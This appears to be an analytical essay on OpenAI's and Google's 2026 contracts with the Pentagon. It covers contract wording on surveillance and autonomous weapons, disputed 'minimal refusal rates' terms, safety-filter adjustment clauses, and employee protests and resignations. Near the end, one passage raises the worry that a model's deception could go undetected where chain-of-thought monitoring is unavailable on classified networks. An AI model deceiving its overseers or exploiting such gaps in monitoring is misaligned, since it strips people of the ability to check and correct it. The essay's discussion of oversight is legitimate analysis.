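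It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful request. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI claims full discretion over what the stack blocks. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman points out that the answer depends on unpublished wording. In a January memo, Pete Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would object to OpenAI blocking lawful requests. Tillipman reads the memo as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

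At a second staff meeting, on 3 March, Altman acknowledged how much depends on the Pentagon's patience. He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If a competitor's model became good enough, OpenAI would have to choose between keeping its classifiers and keeping the Pentagon as a customer. The appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic increased the pressure, because the majority counted a supplier's trained refusals as part of the security risk.

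### Engineers and researchers "in the loop"

A person "in the loop" of a weapon system normally has to approve each attack. OpenAI uses the phrase more loosely. In its announcement, it promised that cleared engineers would help the government use the models, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would "help improve systems over time". The announcement did not give either group the power to approve or stop a use. It also did not specify how many researchers would receive clearances, what they would see or whom they could tell.

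The contract document that The Intercept obtained confirms part of this layer. OpenAI's engineers are to work within the military, helping its staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. They would therefore be close to the uses that their colleagues worry about, but as technical support.

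An engineer at one of these commands might well notice a surveillance programme that no classifier had caught. But Understanding AI points out that reporting a classified programme could damage the engineer's career and bring legal trouble. Google's cleared staff on the Nimbus contract would have had a similar problem. This layer of safeguards therefore depends on a few people who are paid to make the system work and can tell almost nobody if it goes wrong. Neither the public nor most OpenAI employees can check it.

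### What the first contract text prohibited

OpenAI announced a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is much narrower. It bars the models from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In those cases, the Pentagon already had to keep a human in control.

American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, which limits the clause's effect. The main restriction on them is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The contract cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment, but that requirement allows an autonomous weapon that passes the tests.

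The surveillance clause had similar gaps. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" under existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). All of these were in force when the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, in a programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The government had argued that the programme was legal.

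The word "private" was another difficulty, because the government might not regard records on sale from a data broker as private. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said on X that weekend that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. This seems wrong, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought phone location data without a warrant and had concluded in a memo that it did not need one. Mulligan also said that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data, but that the company's contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

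Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the published passage amounted to "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing".

That is a little too harsh, because repeating the law in a contract can change what happens after a breach. OpenAI could not sue the government for violating somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the violation as a breach of contract and terminate the agreement. Tillipman doubts that this would help much, since the use would already have taken place. The Washington Post had also reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

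Termination may be even harder to assess because of the type of agreement. The public database HigherGov lists OpenAI's original Pentagon award as an "Other Transaction", which falls outside the normal procurement rules. The parties have only the rights and remedies they negotiate, and OpenAI has not published those.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI claimed that the Pentagon would have to follow current standards even if laws or policies changed, because the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today". This would be a real concession by the Pentagon, especially on weapons, since it can rewrite its own directive on them. Asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at the time of signing, Mulligan said that was what OpenAI had intended.

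*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) tests the claim against the published wording. The contract gives a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence that describes what the directive requires. Nothing in that sentence makes the 2023 version a term of the contract. Howard and Versweyveld also found no "freezing clause", a provision that only the laws in force at signing will apply. Such clauses, used mostly in international investment agreements, would be pointless if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

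The most relevant precedent Howard and Versweyveld cite is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Some savings banks had taken over failing competitors in return for favourable accounting rules, and had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Congress then changed the rules. They read the Supreme Court as holding that the banks had agreed to obey new laws as they arose, although the government might owe damages for the change. The similar phrase in OpenAI's contract, "consistent with applicable law", would then mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model.

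Another of their precedents, a 1911 case, fits less well. A railway had promised a couple free passes for life, but Congress later banned free passes, so the law prohibited what the contract required. OpenAI's critics instead fear a new law or directive that permits more than before. A customer can promise not to do something that the law allows, which is what Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. OpenAI could have asked for the same kind of promise by writing the current standards into the contract as terms, though Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce an explicit freeze on those standards against the government.

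Other lawyers are also sceptical, but less certain. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed Gao's description. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that the Pentagon could change its own policies whenever it wanted, but that the contract seemed to hold it to existing interpretations of surveillance law. Tillipman finds "limited support" for OpenAI's view in the dated reference to the directive, and thinks the answer depends on how the unpublished text incorporates the directive. Judging by the published text, OpenAI's claim is probably wrong about weapons policy and doubtful about surveillance.

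### The additions of 2 March

Soon after the deal, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and activists chalked "What are the safeguards?" on the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* reported that many employees were also unhappy with it. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it" (The American Bazaar, 2026). But staff opinion was divided, and some employees resented the praise for Anthropic, which had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny.

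Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, Altman announced new wording in a post to employees, which he then shared on X. He wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal. The company had been trying to calm the conflict, he said, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

| | First text, published 28 February | After the additions of 2 March |
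|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, under existing law | Also no "intentional" use for domestic surveillance |
| Purchased personal data | Not mentioned | Included in a ban on "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not excluded | Excluded unless there is a new agreement |
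| Autonomous weapons | Barred only where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The additions addressed the surveillance complaints but did not change the weapons clause. Public and staff pressure very probably led to the additions, since OpenAI defended the original text on Saturday and changed it on Monday. Nobody has published evidence showing how much employees influenced the decision compared with departing customers. Altman addressed employees first, which suggests that he was at least worried about them.

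The Pentagon may have given up little by conceding on surveillance. One of its officials told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". A concession on weapons would have been harder, because the Pentagon wanted to stay free to change its own policy.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers, and Pentagon policy and operational staff. OpenAI called it a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The announcement included no starting date and gave the group no power over contracts or uses, so the group can only advise.

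### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The new text included a sentence covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This was surprisingly close to the limit on analysing bulk data that, by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon had just refused. The Pentagon may have been more willing to please a friendlier supplier, but the sentence also had a qualifier that made it easier to accept.

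The agreement prohibits "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans and says that nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that these words matter because intelligence agencies that buy large datasets generally treat any information about Americans as incidental, even though they know it will be there. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of almost a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

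Tillipman adds that a ban on intentional surveillance can make compliance depend on how officials describe a task. Two analysts could run the same search on phone records from a city near the Mexican border, one to find foreign smugglers and the other to learn where residents go at night. Both would obtain profiles of thousands of Americans, but only the second would clearly have broken the rule. To cover both searches, the contract would need controls on the results, such as separate approval for any output that identifies an American.

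The meaning of "surveillance" is also unclear. The government has long maintained that the word refers only to collecting data, not to searching data it already has. The additions mention the "use" of purchased data, which suggests a broader meaning, but the published text doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument against an absolute ban. Michael complained that Anthropic's wording would have stopped staff from looking someone up on LinkedIn. The qualified ban is still better than none, because an official who openly asked for a list of everyone at a protest would now break the contract and perhaps the law.

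Laperruque considers the exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies meaningful because they buy a great deal of data and have a record of bulk surveillance. But he asks whether an excluded agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it, and what happens in task forces that include both. The exclusion also seems less firmly written than the other terms. It is not in the two new clauses that OpenAI published, and the company said separately that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it. Poulson has reported that OpenAI has a contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking operations. It is not clear that an exclusion for intelligence agencies would apply to Cyber Command.

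### "You don't get to weigh in on that"

Altman held the second staff meeting on Tuesday 3 March, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. He told employees that they might think "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", and continued, "You don't get to weigh in on that." IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* quotes a partial transcript that CNBC obtained.

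Altman was describing the Pentagon's position towards the whole company, although out of context his remark sounds like an order to staff to keep quiet. According to Bloomberg's source, cited in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good or bad, and operational decisions belonged to Hegseth.

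This is defensible, and few people would want a software company to approve air strikes one by one. But it means employees can influence the work only before OpenAI signs a contract or while it designs the safety stack. Staff heard about this deal a few hours before the announcement, which was too late to influence the contract. The design of the safety stack is open mainly to the few who work on the safeguards or have a security clearance. An employee who objected to a particular operation could still resign, but probably without knowing whether OpenAI's models had played any part in it.

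### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned on Saturday 7 March. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisution were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Reuters, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, 2026). In the same statement, she expressed "deep respect" for Altman. Her main complaint was about procedure, as she thought OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails (TechBriefly, 2026).

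Early reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI issued a correction saying that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, was not a researcher, and did not lead the division. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) included the statement as an update. The correction was probably accurate, but OpenAI was also telling other employees and the public that it had not lost one of its hardest people to replace.

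OpenAI confirmed that it had no plans to replace her, so in the cost model her departure added little to C. No one has linked any later change to the contract to her departure. She left five days after the additions on surveillance, which evidently did not satisfy her. She had also objected to weapons, and the additions did not change the weapons clause.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept brought out more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's AI contracts. One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement labelled P00003, bears directly on the safety stack. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

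The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full account, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the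 final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

OpenAI issued a firmer denial. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

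Agencies do release the wrong file by mistake, and OpenAI and the Pentagon agree on the main point. But the lawyer's first answer matched both the request and the paper signed on 6 February. The clause may have been in force for three weeks and disappeared when the parties signed the classified agreement on 27 February. That would fit the Pentagon's statement about active contracts, but it would contradict OpenAI's claim that it never agreed. The later contract has a section with the same heading on "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of that section's text. Outsiders can't settle the matter until the Pentagon releases the correct version of P00003. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles.

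Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, and an army would need a model that answers lawful questions about targets. OpenAI could train such a model and still block requests that cross its red lines. But the clause made no exception for red lines, and OpenAI had promised in February not to supply models with the "guardrails off".

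OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for models that refuse less often. If OpenAI did turn the clause down, that is the best available evidence that it will defend its safety stack against the Pentagon. If it signed, it agreed to train models that rarely refuse, and three weeks later Altman assured staff that nobody would force a model to comply.

### Protection or an answer to the staff

OpenAI's best argument is that contract terms alone are weak protection. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since the Pentagon would always have some power to interpret the terms. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) accepts that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety stack may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the terms Anthropic wanted.

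However, the Pentagon's behaviour is hard to explain if the safety stack is very strong, because a supplier that can change its classifiers whenever it likes has at least as much power to interfere with lawful operations as Anthropic had. Officials may have been less worried about OpenAI because they trusted it or could turn to another supplier. They may also have expected the stack to block very little that they wanted to do.

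Altman presented the safety stack and the red lines to staff before he announced the deal, and he revised the surveillance terms when staff and customers objected. Dario Amodei accused OpenAI of caring mainly about placating its employees, but the timing is equally consistent with a company that shared their concerns. The content of the safeguards is better evidence of OpenAI's motives. The weapons clause mostly serves to reassure, because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit. The ban on deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data probably reduces the risk of surveillance a little. The cloud restriction blocks a use that was unlikely in the near term.

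The safety stack could reduce the risk much more if OpenAI can see how the Pentagon uses its models and can keep blocking a request after an official complains. In September, Evans said the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, and described them without the condition about existing law. OpenAI could support that statement by publishing the clauses or letting an independent reviewer read them. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google accepted weaker ones in April.

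## Google's classified contract of April 2026

When OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, Google was still negotiating. Google's main AI model, Gemini, already powered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. In March Google added agents for tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The talks now concerned classified networks, which the armed forces use for work such as planning missions and choosing targets.

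On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified military AI work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed the deal the next day.

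### Why the letter asked Google to refuse

Employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February had wanted red lines in the contract. The April letter's signatories asked Google to reject every classified workload, because Google cannot see what happens on a network unconnected to its own systems. They warned that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They argued from their expertise that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

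The organisers knew that Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human control. They thought this language was unenforceable, because Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. That would leave staff with no safeguard except trusting the Pentagon and trusting Google's managers to have negotiated well. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London who signed the letter, said management had mainly answered worried staff by encouraging them to trust its judgement. "But it's all left very broad," she told Bloomberg.

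The point about visibility is sound, and Google staff had made it about Project Nimbus in 2021. But the letter demanded a complete refusal, which was more than the argument required and would also rule out classified work that few of the signatories would mind, such as translating documents or scheduling repairs. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, thought the letter set the wrong limit but signed because he preferred it to no limit.

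### The reported terms

Most of what outsiders know about the contract comes from The Information, which quoted parts of it. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires Google to help the government adjust the safety filters on request. PYMNTS quotes more of the clause on the two red lines, in which the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control".

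| | OpenAI's published terms, after the additions of 2 March | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for it | The system "should not" be used for it |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred only where law or policy requires human control | "Should not", including for target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
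| Safety filters | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Google's wording on weapons covers more than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's cloud-only restriction does not rule out. But Google's wording is not binding, so it is not the better clause.

Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calling Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also describes it as more permissive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed but cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, and that the rest could undermine the part that looks stronger.

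### Why "should not" binds nobody

A supplier that accuses a customer of breach of contract has to identify a duty the customer failed to perform. Lawyers usually write duties with "shall" or "must", whereas "should" expresses a recommendation. Bullock told The Information that the phrase means such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. The words "the parties agree" don't change this, because the parties agreed only about what ought to happen.

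If an intelligence office bought the phone-location records of everyone in an American city and had Gemini compile a profile of each resident, Google could complain that the office had ignored a recommendation. But it could not terminate the contract for breach on that ground, though OpenAI perhaps could under its own contract. Even if a court read "should not" as a promise, other clauses would still weaken Google's case. Buying and analysing such records is generally lawful, so the office would have a "lawful government purpose", and Google has no veto over lawful operations.

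The qualification about human oversight weakens the clause further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The grammar also leaves unclear whether the phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the office could profile the whole city as long as somebody supervised the work.

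The clause on safety filters probably matters most in practice, because a filter can work even where Google cannot see how its model is used. Bullock reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. As with the "minimal refusal rates" clause in the OpenAI documents, the Pentagon may only want a model that answers ordinary military questions, but the reported terms make no exception for refusals that protect the two red lines.

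The contract's non-binding wording can still have some effect. A Pentagon lawyer could cite it when refusing a superior's request, and a senator could cite it after learning of a misuse. But it helps Google more, because Google can tell its staff that the contract addresses both of their fears, while the Pentagon gives up nothing. A supplier that adjusts its filters on request is also much less exposed to the charge that the appeals court upheld against Anthropic in September.

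### Turner's bet on one scientist

Turner left Google on 9 June and described his campaign against the deal in two essays, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) and a shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He is a campaigner writing about people who disappointed him, and his account is the only source for most of the private conversations. But he quit without having another job and admits several of his own mistakes.

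In January, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, he began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. By late February he was mainly trying to prevent an "all lawful use" deal with the Pentagon. He ruled out sit-ins, strikes and mass resignations. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few stars could stop a contract by threatening to leave. The cost model's example of the irreplaceable scientist gives the same result.

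Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had publicly condemned Pretti's killing. In 2018, he and DeepMind's founders had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge already committed Dean to leaving if Google accepted "all lawful use" terms, and that he only had to hold Dean to it.

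When Turner wrote to him on 9 February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch. On 26 February Turner posted a message on a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He privately invited them to sign a petition to Dean, and about 250 people signed within a day or two. Early press reports of a letter with more than 100 signatures apparently referred to this petition. Like Anthropic's red line, it asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, and Turner later regretted asking for so little.

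Several senior employees told Turner that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. But Turner wanted a plan that needed only Dean, because management can split a group by offering its most senior members a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a threat needs five people and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding firm, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five will (0.8^5). A plan that relies on one person avoids this problem, but it fails if that person declines.

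Turner also looked for support outside Google. At a conference in Paris, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association promised its members a poll. Turner says that neither the statement nor the poll appeared, and that the association's director gave several reasons, including that Anthropic had already stood firm.

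Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, after Dean had signed the researchers' court brief supporting Anthropic with some encouragement from Turner. Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks Google would otherwise have obtained at least some binding terms. This inference is weak, since Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms and that Google's alternative was to walk away. If Dean had threatened to resign and Pichai had signed anyway, the contract might look the same.

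### The 25-page proposal

Turner's proposal combined contract language with a way to enforce it inside Google. The contract would rule out targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, but would allow uses such as missile defence. Turner took vacation days to write the proposal and says experts in military and surveillance law gave him feedback.

Under Turner's proposal, a seven-seat review body would advise on contracts. The chief scientist would appoint it, Google Cloud would hold two seats, and members would stand aside when their own deals came up. It could delay a deal by at most ten days and would privately advise the chief scientist and Pichai. A yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose any time management overrode the body's advice. Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved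 findings. Turner also added provisions he expected to trade away, including a right to appeal to Alphabet's board.

The body could not have stopped a sale, but it would have told employees when management ignored its advice. In the earlier hypothetical, a powerless review board saves the contract only until the scientist discovers that it is powerless. Turner's yearly report would have shown employees almost automatically if the body was powerless, so management would have had more reason to take it seriously. Turner's proposal is a clear improvement on the outside ethics council that Google announced and dissolved in 2019.

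The design had weaknesses too. A yearly report could reach staff many months after Google signed a contract, and the body could not report misuse that Google itself could not see on a classified network. The design also assumed a conscientious chief scientist, as Turner acknowledges, and Dean, who held that post, left in August.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They didn't respond at first, but after a reminder one of them referred Turner to members of their staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior employees never gave him an assessment, and Google signed the contract a few weeks later.

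Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. For example, the policy staff may have been working on the negotiations and unable to discuss them. But if an employee can write to the chief executive and get a reply without having any effect on the decision, the company has given only the appearance of a hearing.

### The reassurances, tested

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that they would sign one, citing Google's government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the authorities when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers. They may have been sincere, but they were wrong, and anyone who believed them had no reason to organise while the terms were still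 being negotiated.

Another common reassurance was that the Pentagon would get "only API access", meaning that its software would send requests to the model through an interface. Google's spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the contract provides API access, but such access does not in itself limit what people use the model for. If the requests went to Google's own servers, the company could at least inspect them. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers in a secure government data centre with no connection back to the company, in which case it would see none of the requests.

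Turner also worries that deception by the model itself could go unnoticed. DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought for signs of deception, but Google's staff cannot do that on a network they cannot access, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do it.

After Google deleted its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, staff also heard Hassabis say in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner. That claim is hard to defend, since Hassabis had helped announce the change. He may have meant that Google had always weighed benefits against harms, but it cannot do so for a contract that allows any lawful purpose on a network where it doesn't know what those purposes are. When Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel on his last day, many colleagues said they were disappointed.

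Hassabis has long argued for having a say in decisions. He told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but later decided to build "real trust" and help settle safety questions as they arose. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive in the same crisis would own shares in the company, feel loyalty to colleagues and have no duty to disclose anything. He also notes that having a say did not get Hassabis a single binding term in the Pentagon contract.

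As Turner concedes, Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and outsiders cannot know what Google would have signed without him. But such protection depends on one person keeping his position. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, so he may have less influence over the next contract.

### Google's defence

Google presented the contract as normal and patriotic. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the contract extended an existing agreement and that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global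 affairs, wrote to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

Hassabis has similarly argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner answers that someone who fully accepts this could still supply AI for the defensible uses and refuse the others. He is right in principle, but Anthropic had just tried that, and the Pentagon had responded by trying to drive it out of government business. By April, Google's realistic alternative to these terms was probably to stay out of classified work. The Pentagon would then have relied on OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Google alone would have protected few people.

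### The drone swarm contest

Google's internal review did stop one military project that year. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would turn commanders' spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review.

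Google's withdrawal from the contest is the best public evidence that its ethics review can still stop something, and Turner gives the company credit for it. The April letter cannot have caused the withdrawal, which came more than two months earlier. The withdrawal was also an unusual way to reduce risk, because Google publicly gave a reason other than the ethics review, and most staff could not have found the move reassuring. It may have reduced the risk only slightly, since other contestants could still build the system.

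Google's reviewers could act on the project because its purpose was obvious. Google has distinguished between general-purpose and custom products since 2018, and a voice controller for drone swarms is plainly custom. Under the classified contract, Google supplies a general model and the Pentagon later decides how to use it. An officer could use Gemini for part of the same job without a project proposal reaching Google's reviewers.

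### Why the Pentagon hesitated over Google

Earlier protests also gave staff some influence over the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven after employees protested. The court brief for Anthropic added to their concerns. According to a former official, some in the administration feared that Google would sign and then "bow out again".

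Turner claims part of the credit because he had recruited Dean and accounted for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. The brief plausibly delayed the contract a little. In the cost model, such a delay falls under the customer's loss of confidence in its supplier, which had lasted eight years after Maven.

But the hesitation may have made the final terms worse. A supplier with a reputation for backing out has to offer more to be believed, and a nervous customer would want promises not to interfere and to adjust the filters. Google also had less bargaining power than OpenAI, which had signed on the day the Pentagon lost Anthropic and needed a replacement. Two months later, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI or xAI if Google insisted on more. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more, or whether Google simply cared less about the terms.

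### The resignations of 2026

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned in June. He wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*) and that "proactively harming people is not something that I can or will be involved with" (eWeek, *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*). He also objected to Google quietly abandoning its climate goals, and complained that top managers made such decisions without internal debate. When Turner published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

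Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. At DeepMind she had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she objected to Google's work for the American and Israeli armed forces. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that in 2025 a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" as aggressive language.

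By late October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) had reported that two researchers had left, and cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Without a number, we can't compare these departures with the dozen or so resignations over Maven. Others protested but stayed, including the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch, who publicly criticised the deal.

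Liguori spoke out although she had signed an agreement never to disparage Google. DeepMind staff were challenging this lifetime clause and said it could also silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024. At both companies, people who left gained more freedom to criticise, but the company did not reverse the decision they had objected to.

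### Jeff Dean's departure

Dean left on 5 August, after 27 years at Google, to start a company with several colleagues. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information ties the departure to the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google is investing in the new company, which is some evidence against a connection, because such an investment would be unusual after a resignation in protest.

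Many other people were leaving DeepMind that summer for reasons that had little to do with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. But another Fortune article (2026) lists "a bruising internal fight over defense contracts", delayed models and earlier departures as reasons insiders thought Google had lost its way. The contract may therefore have hurt morale without being the main reason any particular prominent employee left.

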